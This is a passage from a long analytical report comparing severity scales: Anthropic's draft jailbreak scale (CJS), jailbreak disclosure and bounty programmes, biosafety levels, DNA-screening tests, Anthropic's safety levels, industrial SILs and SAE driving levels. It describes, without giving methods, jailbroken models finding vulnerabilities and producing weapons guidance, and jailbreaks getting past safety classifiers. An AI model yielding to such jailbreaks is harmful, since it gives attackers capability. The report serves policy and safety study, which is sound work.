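Anthropic's most instructive example uses Log4Shell, a vulnerability made public in December 2021 in logging software that many Java programs contain. In the draft's hypothetical scenario, someone jailbreaks an AI model and the model identifies the flaw.

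The first case is set in December 2021, when no other tool or model can find Log4Shell. An ordinary user finds it by accident with the model's help, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-4. In the second case, on the same date, a professional attack tester finds it through elaborate prompting, and the rating falls to CJS-2. 新智元 attributes the lower rating to the expert's existing knowledge. The difficulty of the prompting would also reduce the scores for ease and discoverability.

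In the third case, someone gets the same answer from a present-day model. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the jailbreak adds no capability and is rated CJS-0. The model's behaviour is essentially the same in all three cases, but the baseline changed between the first and the third.

A CJS level therefore means little without a date. The main score includes factors that change over time, so two careful scorers could correctly give the same jailbreak different levels six months apart. CVSS puts such factors in optional threat metrics. Its base score is supposed to stay constant, so two different base scores for one flaw mean that somebody has made a mistake.

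CJS rates a jailbreak by what an attacker gains, while Anthropic's classifiers rely largely on the kind of work requested. A jailbreak can therefore get past the classifiers and still be rated CJS-0.

### Testing the design

Adding up the axis scores hides differences between jailbreaks. Suppose one jailbreak gives attackers only a slight advantage, but covers many tasks, works from a single prompt and is public. It scores 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7. Another gives top experts a large advantage across many tasks, takes some effort to use, and is known only to a trusted researcher. It scores 4 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 7. Both get the same provisional level, though a developer might reasonably rush to block the first and take time to repair the second more carefully.

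Anthropic allows a jailbreak's level to be raised when the sum understates the danger, but not lowered when the sum overstates it. Publishing the four scores beside the level, as CVSS scores are published with a vector string, would at least let readers tell the two cases apart.

The arithmetic needs more support. Adding points can make sense on a scale where each level is several times worse than the last, because adding logarithms multiplies the numbers behind them. But this requires a point for discoverability to multiply the danger by about as much as a point for capability gain, and Anthropic offers no data showing that it does. CVSS has faced the same complaint. In a 2018 critique cited by Wunder and colleagues, Spring and others found no empirical or theoretical justification for its formula.

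The baseline is a bigger problem, because a disagreement about it can move a jailbreak from CJS-4 to CJS-0. The draft compares the jailbroken model with the tools an attacker already has, including scanners, public exploit kits and other widely available models, but gives no dated list of them. Scorers could disagree about whether a model counts as available if only paying customers can use it, or if it must also be jailbroken to give the answer. If models that need a jailbreak count as available, several developers with equally weak safeguards could each rate their own jailbreaks CJS-0 by pointing to the others' models.

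Anthropic defends the moving baseline by arguing that if many models can find a flaw, it is better to let Fable 5 find and fix it too, because defenders also benefit. This argument is persuasive for finding flaws, since a defender who learns of one can repair it. It is weaker for writing attack code, so the company tries to block that regardless.

Who does the scoring also matters, because a developer usually sees a report first, and a low level protects its reputation and product. 新智元 observes that Anthropic both wrote the rules and benefits most from them, and that the jailbreak behind the June recall would have scored zero for capability gain. That zero depends on Anthropic's own tests and its choice of baseline. Officials did not agree with that baseline, so they and Anthropic would still have disagreed in June, this time about the score.

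The ban on lowering a level gives some protection here, because a company that calculates CJS-3 cannot then lower it to CJS-1. But the ban does not prevent a low initial score. A developer that judges capability gain to be zero never has to score the other axes, and on a literal reading of the draft, such a finding never reaches the stage where judgement could raise it.

Anthropic has published its reasoning, invited criticism, and opened a programme for researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5. Outsiders can therefore dispute a score if they know enough about the jailbreak. The draft does not report whether independent scorers assign the same severity level to a jailbreak. A trial like that of Wunder and colleagues, with scorers from a developer, a government and an outside laboratory rating the same reports, would be cheap and would show which axis causes the most disagreement.

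Resilient Cyber also objects that the four axes do not cover what the model can reach. The same jailbreak is much more serious in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. As with CVSS, where this objection is familiar, each organisation would have to add that information itself, and Resilient Cyber expects that most will not.

### Getting jailbreaks reported

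A jailbreak has to be reported before anyone else can score it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers often have nowhere safe to report one. Barton-Cooper manages research at the training programme MATS, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers.

By their account, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies run bounty programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must sign a non-disclosure agreement and cannot see the rubric used to grade their submissions. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a jailbreak that worked across many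 harmful topics, included evidence that it produced weapons guidance, and received only an automated reply.

Anthropic's new programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open than its weapons programme. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the June recall, because Anthropic keeps the weapons programme closed even though the risk there is no smaller.

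They want developers to publish their rubrics and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only if its leadership approved, and the overrides would appear in published statistics. Non-disclosure agreements would still cover harmful outputs and full prompts. But researchers could notify governments and other affected developers, and could describe their work in general terms once a fix was in place.

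In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports all year, grade them on one rubric, notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and allow a limited period for repairs before publication. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process, but it still depends on developers choosing to respond.

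Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for jailbreaks, because repairs need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Even where Google is right about repairs, a developer or a government can still use a jailbreak report to learn how exposed a model is.

The clearinghouse would address the self-grading problem in CJS more directly than any change to the axes. It would also hold many working jailbreaks, so it would need very strong security. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support CJS and want developers to extend the work to other catastrophic risks.

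### Rival scales and a wider proposal

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security risks, is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System that covers jailbreaks as well as other problems, such as poisoned training data and misaligned agents. It had reached version 0.8 by July. Resilient Cyber considers OWASP the natural home for a jailbreak scale, since a scale owned by the companies being rated will have difficulty gaining credibility. The article's author discloses being a founding member of the project, whose other founders include people from NIST, the National Security Agency, Google and Anthropic.

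0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score from 0 to 10 for ranking jailbreaks, together with tests that decide whether a finding qualifies for a bounty. In its weapons test, a program checks the model's answer for particular kinds of dangerous content, and a result of 70% is enough to qualify. CJS instead measures how much the answer adds to existing tools, so an answer copied from a public manual could do well on 0DIN's test and get CJS-0. FAR.AI measures difficulty by how much it costs to break a model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that two of four leading models "each broke for under $300", while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not break.

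In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own CVSS-style rating. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). These criteria are close to Anthropic's, and Anthropic belongs to the Forum, so the proposal may well have developed from the July draft. The other members are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Frontier Model Forum, *The AI Security Landscape*).

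If all six companies used the same rating, there would be less risk of every developer having its own scale and customers having to translate between them, which is Resilient Cyber's main concern. But the Forum is an industry body, so its backing alone would not make the scoring independent.

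## Biosafety levels and other standards in biology

Biosafety levels grade the precautions a laboratory takes before work begins, whereas CVSS and the jailbreak scales modelled on it rate a weakness after someone has found it. The levels run from 1 to 4, and laboratories in many countries use them. Anthropic borrowed the idea in 2023 for its policy on dangerous AI abilities. Biologists have also spent years arguing over the definition of "gain-of-function" research, and have measured how far different programs agree when screening orders for synthetic DNA.

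### The four levels

In 1974 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, formed a committee to advise on experiments that join DNA from different organisms. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the committee published guidelines in 1976 that required funded institutions to set up their own biosafety committees. By 1979 NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had a framework of four biosafety levels.

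The levels now appear in the CDC and NIH manual *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, which was first published in 1984 and is in its sixth edition. The manual is based on two principles, containment and risk assessment. Containment combines working practices, safety equipment and building design, and each level adds to the measures required at the one below.

| Level | Example organism | Main precautions |
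|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | *E. coli* K-12, a harmless laboratory strain | Work on an open bench, a sink for washing hands, no food or drink |
| BSL-2 | *Staphylococcus aureus*, which infects wounds | Restricted access, trained staff, a ventilated safety cabinet for work that could splash or create a mist |
| BSL-3 | *Mycobacterium tuberculosis*, which causes tuberculosis | All open handling inside cabinets, two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inwards |
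| BSL-4 | Ebola virus | Air-supplied suits or sealed cabinets, an isolated zone with its own filtered air, a shower on the way out |

BSL-2 mainly protects staff from cuts, splashes and swallowing something by accident. BSL-3 is for organisms that can cause serious disease when people breathe them in, which is why its requirements emphasize doors and airflow.

### Choosing a level

Biologists also sort organisms into four risk groups by how much harm each can do to a person and a community. A group 3 organism does not always need a BSL-3 laboratory. The University of Illinois warns in its guidance that the two scales "correlate with but do not equate to" each other. NIH places HIV in risk group 3, for example, but hospital laboratories routinely test blood for it at BSL-2, because the virus does not spread through the air and the samples are small. A laboratory growing large volumes of concentrated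 virus needs BSL-3.

The World Health Organization (WHO) came to think that its laboratory biosafety manual had encouraged people to match a pathogen's risk group directly to a biosafety level. In a draft of the fourth edition, WHO called this a misconception and pointed out that risk also depends on the procedure and the competence of the staff. The final version, from 2020, replaced the numbered levels with core requirements, heightened controls and maximum containment.

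Because of this flexibility, two careful assessors may choose different levels for the same work. *An 8-step procedure-specific risk framework enables reproducible biosafety level assignment* (2026) proposes a fixed sequence of steps to reduce that variation.

### What the levels settled

The levels gave laboratories, funders and inspectors a common language. The funder, architect and inspector of a BSL-3 laboratory can all start from the same short description. The language also spread abroad. *China's regulatory regime for medical biotechnology* traces the country's 1985 rules on storing bacterial strains to the American and WHO manuals. China opened its first BSL-3 laboratory in 1987.

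There is much less evidence that laboratories apply the levels consistently. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (2026) finds that management and minimum building requirements still lack real standardisation. It describes certification to ISO 35001, a management standard for biological risk, as having some promise. It also suggests that laboratory accidents are more common than the published record shows, because many places do not require reporting. Without reliable accident figures, it is hard to show how much the levels have improved safety.

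Biosafety levels also don't determine whether an experiment should happen at all. A BSL-4 laboratory may be the safest place for an experiment that makes a virus more contagious, but a funder still has to decide whether to pay for the experiment.

### The dispute over "gain-of-function"

In its broad sense, gain-of-function research gives an organism a new property or strengthens one it already has. Much of this work is ordinary, such as adapting a virus to mice so that researchers can test drugs in them. The worry is about a small share of experiments that could make a dangerous pathogen spread more easily or kill more people. Because the term can mean either the whole field or only these experiments, two people can agree about which experiments a laboratory ran and still disagree about whether it did gain-of-function research.

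This happened with NIH grants that supported work on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Anthony Fauci, then head of NIH's infectious disease institute, told senators in 2021 that NIH had not funded gain-of-function research there, and Senator Rand Paul insisted that it had. Fauci relied on the narrow definition in government policy, while Paul used the broad one. In 2024 NIH's principal deputy director, Lawrence Tabak, told Congress that it depended on the definition, and that NIH had funded such research in the generic sense of the term.

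The narrow definition came from a 2017 policy that required extra review for research expected to produce enhanced pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. The government's biosecurity advisory board, NSABB (2023), warned that this emphasis on "highly" could lead reviewers to overlook other work with pandemic potential. A virus that kills one patient in 200 might not seem highly virulent, but it could kill millions if it spread widely.

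A 2024 policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025, lowered the threshold for oversight to pathogens likely to spread widely and cause at least moderate disease. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a replacement policy. Universities had already prepared for the 2024 rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that NIH withdrew its instructions for carrying them out, and that by 9 May no other agency had explained how it would apply the new order. Reason (2025) reported that the order used a broader definition and promised new restrictions within a few months, but the restrictions took more than fourteen months.

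The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It describes itself as a move from a list-based approach to a risk-based one. Research meets the new definition if it passes two tests:

- It aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes. These include making an organism more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, changing which hosts it can infect, and recreating an extinct one.
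- It could have "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that overwhelms the health system.

The government will not fund research that meets the definition. Research that only has the potential to meet it may go ahead after an independent board reviews it. The policy explains "potential" as a likelihood that relevant experts consider non-trivial. It gives no figure for that likelihood or for "substantial risk", although the threshold between requiring a review and refusing funding lies somewhere between them.

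Scientists first judge for themselves whether a project raises concern, and must attest to their judgement in writing. The board may audit up to a quarter of the attestations of no concern, and an institution that commits a violation can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years. A cautious university may therefore report too much or avoid whole areas of research. Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research* reports a warning from the American Society for Microbiology that the restrictions could weaken the country's response to outbreaks.

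The definition also mixes facts with values. A footnote tells readers to weigh the benefit of research that leads to new medical treatments against its possible harm. Two reviewers could agree on everything a modified virus might do and still classify the project differently because one values a resulting vaccine more.

Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue guidance for their own programmes. The 2025 suspension stays in force until both that guidance and the review process are in place. American researchers have worked under successive definitions for nearly a decade and do not yet know how officials will apply the latest one.

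### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order custom-made DNA from companies. To stop someone from ordering parts of a dangerous virus, many of these companies screen each order with software. If the software flags a sequence, the company checks the customer more closely before filling the order. ISO 20688-2, an international standard published in 2024, covers the production and quality control of synthetic genes and includes requirements on biosecurity screening.

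A requirement to screen does not specify which sequences to flag. US guidance from 2023 defined a "sequence of concern" as a stretch of at least 200 DNA letters, or the equivalent length of protein, whose best match is a federally controlled organism or toxin. It exempted sequences that also occur in organisms that are not controlled, and recommended screening down to 50 letters by 2026.

In *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, a NIST-led team (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) checked whether different programs applied this definition the same way. In an earlier pilot, described in *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set*, software developers and DNA companies worked together to build a prototype test.

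1. It collected genes linked to disease from controlled bacteria and viruses, and kept 200-letter fragments that it could find only in controlled organisms.
2. It took harmless fragments of the same length from five bacteria and five viruses that infect only bacteria.
3. It drew about 250 fragments of each of the four kinds, 999 in all, then shuffled them and removed the labels.
4. Four developers ran the set through their own programs, and NIST ran it through two more.
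5. NIST compared the answers with its labels and discussed the differences with the developers.

All six programs gave the same answer as NIST for 923 of the 999 fragments, or 92%. One program disagreed with NIST on 72 of the rest, and two disagreed on the other four, so a majority vote would have matched NIST on every fragment. Each program caught at least 95% of the 499 dangerous fragments. The weakest missed 24, and the best three missed one each.

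The researchers could trace many of the disagreements to a cause. Two programs passed a fragment of the mpox virus. The fragment's DNA is unique to mpox, but it codes for a piece of protein also found in cowpox, and the guidance does not specify whether "the same sequence" means the same DNA or the same protein. Another program passed a gene from the bacterium that causes tularaemia because it treated the gene as "housekeeping", meaning part of a cell's routine metabolism. Screening programs usually exempt such genes, but no guidance defines them. Of the 33 harmless fragments that at least one program flagged, 17 came from *E. coli* K-12, which has close relatives that cause disease.

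Laird and colleagues also have a before-and-after comparison, which is rare for a standard. One developer had a version of its program that predated its work with the others to align their databases. With this older version included, the number of fragments that at least one program got wrong rises from 76 to 214. After the developer aligned its database, its program performed about as well as the rest. The comparison covers only one program, but it is direct evidence that work on shared definitions reduced disagreement.

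The programs agreed far more often than the CVSS users whom Wunder and colleagues surveyed, but NIST aimed to use clear-cut cases, while the survey used contentious ones. Several of the programs' developers also co-authored the DNA study.

The results show that the programs are fairly reliable on the current definition, but they are weaker evidence of whether the screening would stop someone dangerous. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes a 2024 test in which researchers ordered disguised DNA from which a laboratory could have rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus. Of 38 companies, 36 were willing to supply it. The industry's consortium called the test misleading because the companies knew that the orders had links to prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It maintained that its members had screened both the orders and the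 customer correctly.

AI design software raises a further problem because it can produce proteins that work like a known toxin but have a different sequence. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026) tests whether programs that recognise natural sequences also recognise such variants.

Under NIST's proposed pass mark, a company would have to catch 95% of dangerous sequences and get 75% of all answers right. Laird and colleagues chose these figures partly because every program they tested could reach them. That is a practical way to start, but the figures reflect what current software can do and don't establish how many missed orders the public should tolerate.

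### How Anthropic borrowed the levels

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic wrote were "modeled loosely after" the US biosafety levels. ASL-1 was for systems that pose no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program, ASL-2 for the chatbots of the time, and ASL-3 for models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic left the higher levels to be defined later. If a model showed the abilities of the next level, the company would not train or release it further until the matching protections were in place.

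At first, "ASL-3" could mean either a dangerous model or the protections around it. In October 2024, Anthropic began using "capability threshold" for what a model can do and kept "ASL" for the safeguards. Biologists make much the same distinction between an organism's risk group and a laboratory's biosafety level.

Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before it had established that the model needed it. *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that the company's policy required the higher level if a model had reached a threshold, or if the company could not yet show that the model was far enough below one. Earlier tests had shown that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3. For Opus 4, Anthropic chose to apply the protections while it continued to study the model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

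Anthropic's protections against misuse were classifiers that block help with such weapons, monitoring, and a bounty programme for jailbreaks. It also used more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so that copying a file as large as the weights would take long enough for someone to notice. The controls were meant to stop capable criminal or terrorist groups. Anthropic narrowed the security standard that same month so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

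Such a precautionary decision is defensible, and laboratories treat unidentified samples similarly. But it means the "ASL-3" label on Opus 4 did not indicate a measured level of danger. An outsider could infer from the label which protections Anthropic had applied and that the company was unsure, but not whether the model had passed or failed a particular test.

### What the current policy keeps

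Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The policy still uses ASLs to describe existing protections but no longer uses them for future abilities, because Anthropic found lists of required controls "overly rigid". Instead, a developer should make a strong argument that the risk is low, and may choose how to make it.

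In March 2025 Anthropic had already withdrawn a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it built models at the level below, explaining that dangerous abilities do not naturally fall into discrete levels. Measuring these abilities was also becoming harder. In February 2026 the company wrote that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

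Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company also dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, and that it had never clearly defined ASL-4. They think being honest about this is better than retaining a promise the company would not honor, and they welcome the new public risk reports. But they note that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Eleven other companies have adopted frameworks like the original, so a change at Anthropic may affect what they promise too.

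The US government's biology policy and Anthropic's AI policy both moved away from lists in 2026. Both can now address dangers that nobody had listed, but their decisions are harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic's policy acknowledges that developers may disagree greatly about what makes a good risk assessment, and it suggests that outside bodies should eventually judge the arguments.

### How well the comparison holds

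Biosafety levels work best for known organisms. A sample of tuberculosis bacteria in a freezer is much the same a year later, and a laboratory in another country can look up the species and find the recommended precautions. A list of dangerous AI models would soon be out of date, because developers retrain their models, customers connect them to new tools, and a better prompt can bring out an ability that the first testers missed. Anthropic compared new AI models to cars that might spontaneously develop a dangerous ability, such as a rocket boost.

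Containment also means something different for AI. A BSL-4 laboratory keeps Ebola away from the public, whereas a company releases an AI model so that millions of people can use it. The ASL-3 classifiers block some requests but leave the model available. Protecting model weights from theft is more like biological containment, since stolen weights, like an escaped virus, can spread beyond anyone's control. But a thief can get a perfect, ready-to-run copy of the weights over a network, while someone who steals a pathogen still has to keep it alive and know how to handle it.

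However, living things are less stable than this contrast implies. Viruses mutate and researchers alter them, which is why the government found a list of organisms inadequate for gain-of-function research. A new AI model resembles a modified virus more than a catalogued one, because its developers have to estimate its properties before they can measure them. The gain-of-function dispute may therefore be a better, though less encouraging, guide for AI than the four biosafety levels.

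Defenders of the comparison can answer that biosafety also began with judgements made under uncertainty. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned to join DNA from a monkey virus to bacterial DNA. *Promoting biotechnology applications in China through effective biosafety education and communication* recounts how his work alarmed other biologists after they heard about it at a meeting in June 1971. Nobody knew whether such hybrids would be harmless or spread disease. NIH wrote its 1976 guidelines before anyone could measure the danger, then relaxed them within a few years as researchers gained experience. On this view, setting rough levels for AI and revising them is better than waiting for a mature science of AI testing.

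This is a good argument for starting early, but biology had two advantages. A public funder wrote the rules and could withhold money from institutions that ignored them, while Anthropic writes, applies and revises its own policy. Biologists could also build up experience with the same strains over many years. The US manual has had six editions since 1984, while Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Some of Anthropic's revisions reflect useful learning, but a regulator comparing two models released six months apart may find that the company assessed them under different rules.

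## Safety levels in industrial control and automated driving

Biosafety levels set out precautions, whereas safety integrity levels (SILs), which run from 1 to 4, limit how often a protective function in a machine may fail. The SAE levels, from 0 to 5, describe how a car and its driver share the driving.

### From a hazard to a target

Safety integrity levels (SILs) come from IEC 61508, the IEC's general standard for electrical and computerised systems that protect people from machinery. Ladkin (2008) dates the standard to 1997 and notes that Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses it to judge whether the risk from a safety-critical system is "as low as reasonably practicable", as English law requires.

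The standard defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and safety as freedom from intolerable risk. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, repeats these definitions and adds that what counts as tolerable depends on the context and the current state of the art.

Engineers begin with a hazard analysis, listing what could hurt someone, how, and how badly. They try to design each hazard away, then add guards and protective devices, and rely on warnings to users only for what remains. The protective measures include safety functions, which are actions that keep a machine in a safe state, such as cutting the power to a saw when someone opens its guard. Engineers set a target safety integrity level (SIL) for each safety function, not for the machine as a whole.

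PR electronics, an equipment maker, lists the bands on a reference poster. The third column converts the hourly rates into years of non-stop running.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, continuous operation | About one failure in | Failures when called on, for functions that rarely act |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
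| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 110,000 years | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

Take a fairground ride whose electronic control continuously limits its speed.

1. The operator and the regulator agree to tolerate one serious accident from overspeeding every 10,000 years.
2. The ride runs for 2,000 hours a year, so this is one accident in 20 million hours, or 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.
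3. They estimate that one in four failures of the speed control would seriously injure someone. The control may therefore fail four times as often as that, or 2 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour.
4. This rate is in the band for SIL 2.

If the regulator instead assumed that every failure would injure someone, the target would stay at 5 × 10⁻⁸ and the ride would need SIL 3. IEC 61508 does not supply the tolerable rate in step 1 or the estimate in step 3, but anyone who disagrees with the result can see which number to dispute. A control could also meet SIL 2 and still fail almost five times as often as this ride allows, because the SIL 2 band is coarser than the target.

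A boiler's relief valve acts only when the pressure gets too high, so whether it opens when needed matters more than its failures per hour. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* calculates the allowed probability of failure in such cases by dividing the tolerable rate of accidents by the rate of demands. If one burst in 5,000 years is tolerable and the pressure surges every ten years, the valve can fail at most once in 500 surges, which corresponds to SIL 2.

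Some functions fall between the two cases because they act often but not continuously. NTNU and SINTEF, a Norwegian university and a research institute, point out that IEC 61511, the version of the standard for process plants, allows either measure for these functions but gives no guidance on choosing. The choice can change the required SIL. If a function has to act once a month and one accident in 1,000 years is tolerable, Omron's formula allows one failure in 12,000 demands, which is SIL 4. The same accident rate is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is only SIL 2 even if every failure causes an accident.

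Industries can reduce such differences by agreeing on levels in advance. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Application of IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 in the Norwegian Petroleum Industry* (2020) provides 250 pages of guidance with recommended SILs, presumably so that companies do not each work out their own and reach different answers.

### Software does not wear out

Engineers can estimate how often a valve spring will fail from wear by studying thousands of similar springs. A programming mistake, by contrast, causes the same failure whenever the same conditions arise. IEC 61508 calls this a systematic failure, meaning one that people can eliminate only by changing the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or similar factors.

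Testing alone cannot show that such failures are rare enough. To be 95% confident that the ride's control fails less than 2 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, testers would need about 15 million hours without a failure, or 1,700 years of non-stop running.

The software part of IEC 61508 therefore sets out development practices, such as writing precise requirements, tracing each one to the code, reviewing the code and testing it in a structured way. Higher SILs require more rigorous use of these practices. The engineering company ABB describes the evidence for a SIL as "far more than a quantitative exercise", because assessors also examine the system's architecture and how well its designers guarded against systematic faults.

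For software, a SIL is a failure-rate target supported mainly by evidence about how the software was developed. TR 5469 describes the knowledge of how to avoid systematic faults in conventional software as robust. But no formula converts a code review into failures per hour, so an assessor who accepts software at SIL 3 is partly trusting that good development practice makes failures rare.

### Who watches the road

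SAE International, an American association of engineers, first published J3016 in 2014. The standard sorts driving features by who performs the "dynamic driving task", which includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what happens there.

| Level | Steering and speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over when the feature cannot cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking | Driver | Driver |
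| 1 | Car does one, driver does the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Car does both | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Car | Car | Driver, when the car asks |
| 4 | Car, within set limits such as one city | Car | Car |
| 5 | Car, wherever a person could drive | Car | Car |

The most important step is from level 2 to level 3. A level 2 car can steer and brake by itself, but the person behind the wheel must watch the road at all times. At level 3, that person may look away but must be ready to take over.

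A driving feature's level depends on what its manufacturer designed it to do, so assigning a level doesn't require measuring how well the feature drives. A level 4 shuttle remains level 4 even if it regularly hits kerbs.

American regulators took up the levels quickly. The Department of Transportation indicated in federal guidance in 2016 and 2017 that it intended to use them, according to a letter from the campaign groups Center for Auto Safety and Consumer Watchdog (2018). California's rules use the same idea. According to the California Public Utilities Commission, they define an autonomous vehicle as one whose technology can drive without a person controlling or monitoring it, which in SAE terms begins at level 3. The UN body that writes vehicle rules described its 2020 regulation on automated lane keeping as the first binding one for level 3.

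### The dispute over Tesla's names

Tesla used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" for driver-assistance software that was undisputedly level 2. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, investigated Teslas that hit stationary emergency vehicles. Its *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) records that Tesla itself described Autopilot as level 2. IoT World Today's *Tesla Accused of False Advertising Autopilot, Full Self-Driving Features* (2022) gives the same level for both systems.

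California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, filed complaints against Tesla in July 2022. It objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" and to marketing that described trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla replied that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 respectively and had implicitly approved them, and that the case violated its right to free speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023).

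An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and sided with the DMV. The judge wrote that a reasonable consumer would probably believe a car with "Full Self-Driving Capability" can travel safely without a driver's constant attention. The Daily Dot's *California may suspend Tesla sales after judge flags “autopilot” as misleading* quotes the judge's conclusion that this belief is wrong "both as a technological matter and as a legal matter".

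The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced on 16 December that the department accepted the findings but would permanently stay the manufacturing suspension and give Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before its dealer licence was at risk. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". On 17 February 2026, California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep both licences.

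Tesla complied but also sued. Its complaint, dated 13 February, asked a court to reverse the finding, arguing that the DMV had never proved that consumers were confused. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* counters that a poll presented by Tesla's own expert found about a third of buyers at least partly confused. The article is openly critical of Tesla, and the poll can also support the company's case, since most buyers in it apparently understood. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

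Courts elsewhere reached different results on related claims. On 29 October a court in Seoul rejected a demand for refunds by 88 owners who had bought Full Self-Driving between 2019 and 2022. Colliander (2026), in *Domstol*, reports that the owners read the name as a promise of level 5. The court found that Tesla had made no such promise, and that buyers should have known further features depended on technical progress and official approval.

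A US federal appeals court ruled that Californian Tesla buyers could not sue as a group because they could not show that they had all seen the same claim about the cars' hardware. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether the claim was false. The buyers have since asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

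The California decision concerned what a reasonable buyer would believe, and the Seoul one what Tesla had agreed to deliver, so they do not contradict each other about what the cars can do. J3016 does not settle either question, although it advises against the term "self-driving" because people mean different things by it.

The shared definition still helped, because nobody had to test a Tesla to establish that its driver must watch the road, and the DMV case could concentrate on the marketing. But J3016 gave Tesla no reason to change the names, and in California it did so only under threat of a suspension. In Europe, Tesla began using "Tesla Assisted Driving" while seeking approval for the system. Dutch regulators had approved it in April with the warning that a car using it "is not self-driving", according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators*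 (2026).

### Higher levels and safer machines

A higher SIL means that a function is allowed to fail less often, whereas a higher SAE level means that the car takes on more of the driving, which could make a journey safer or more dangerous. Electrek reports that in October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas after linking Full Self-Driving to 58 incidents, focusing on cars that ran red lights or drove into oncoming lanes. Because the system is classified as level 2, the driver was supposed to be watching the road, but investigators need records of crashes and distance driven to find out how safe the system is.

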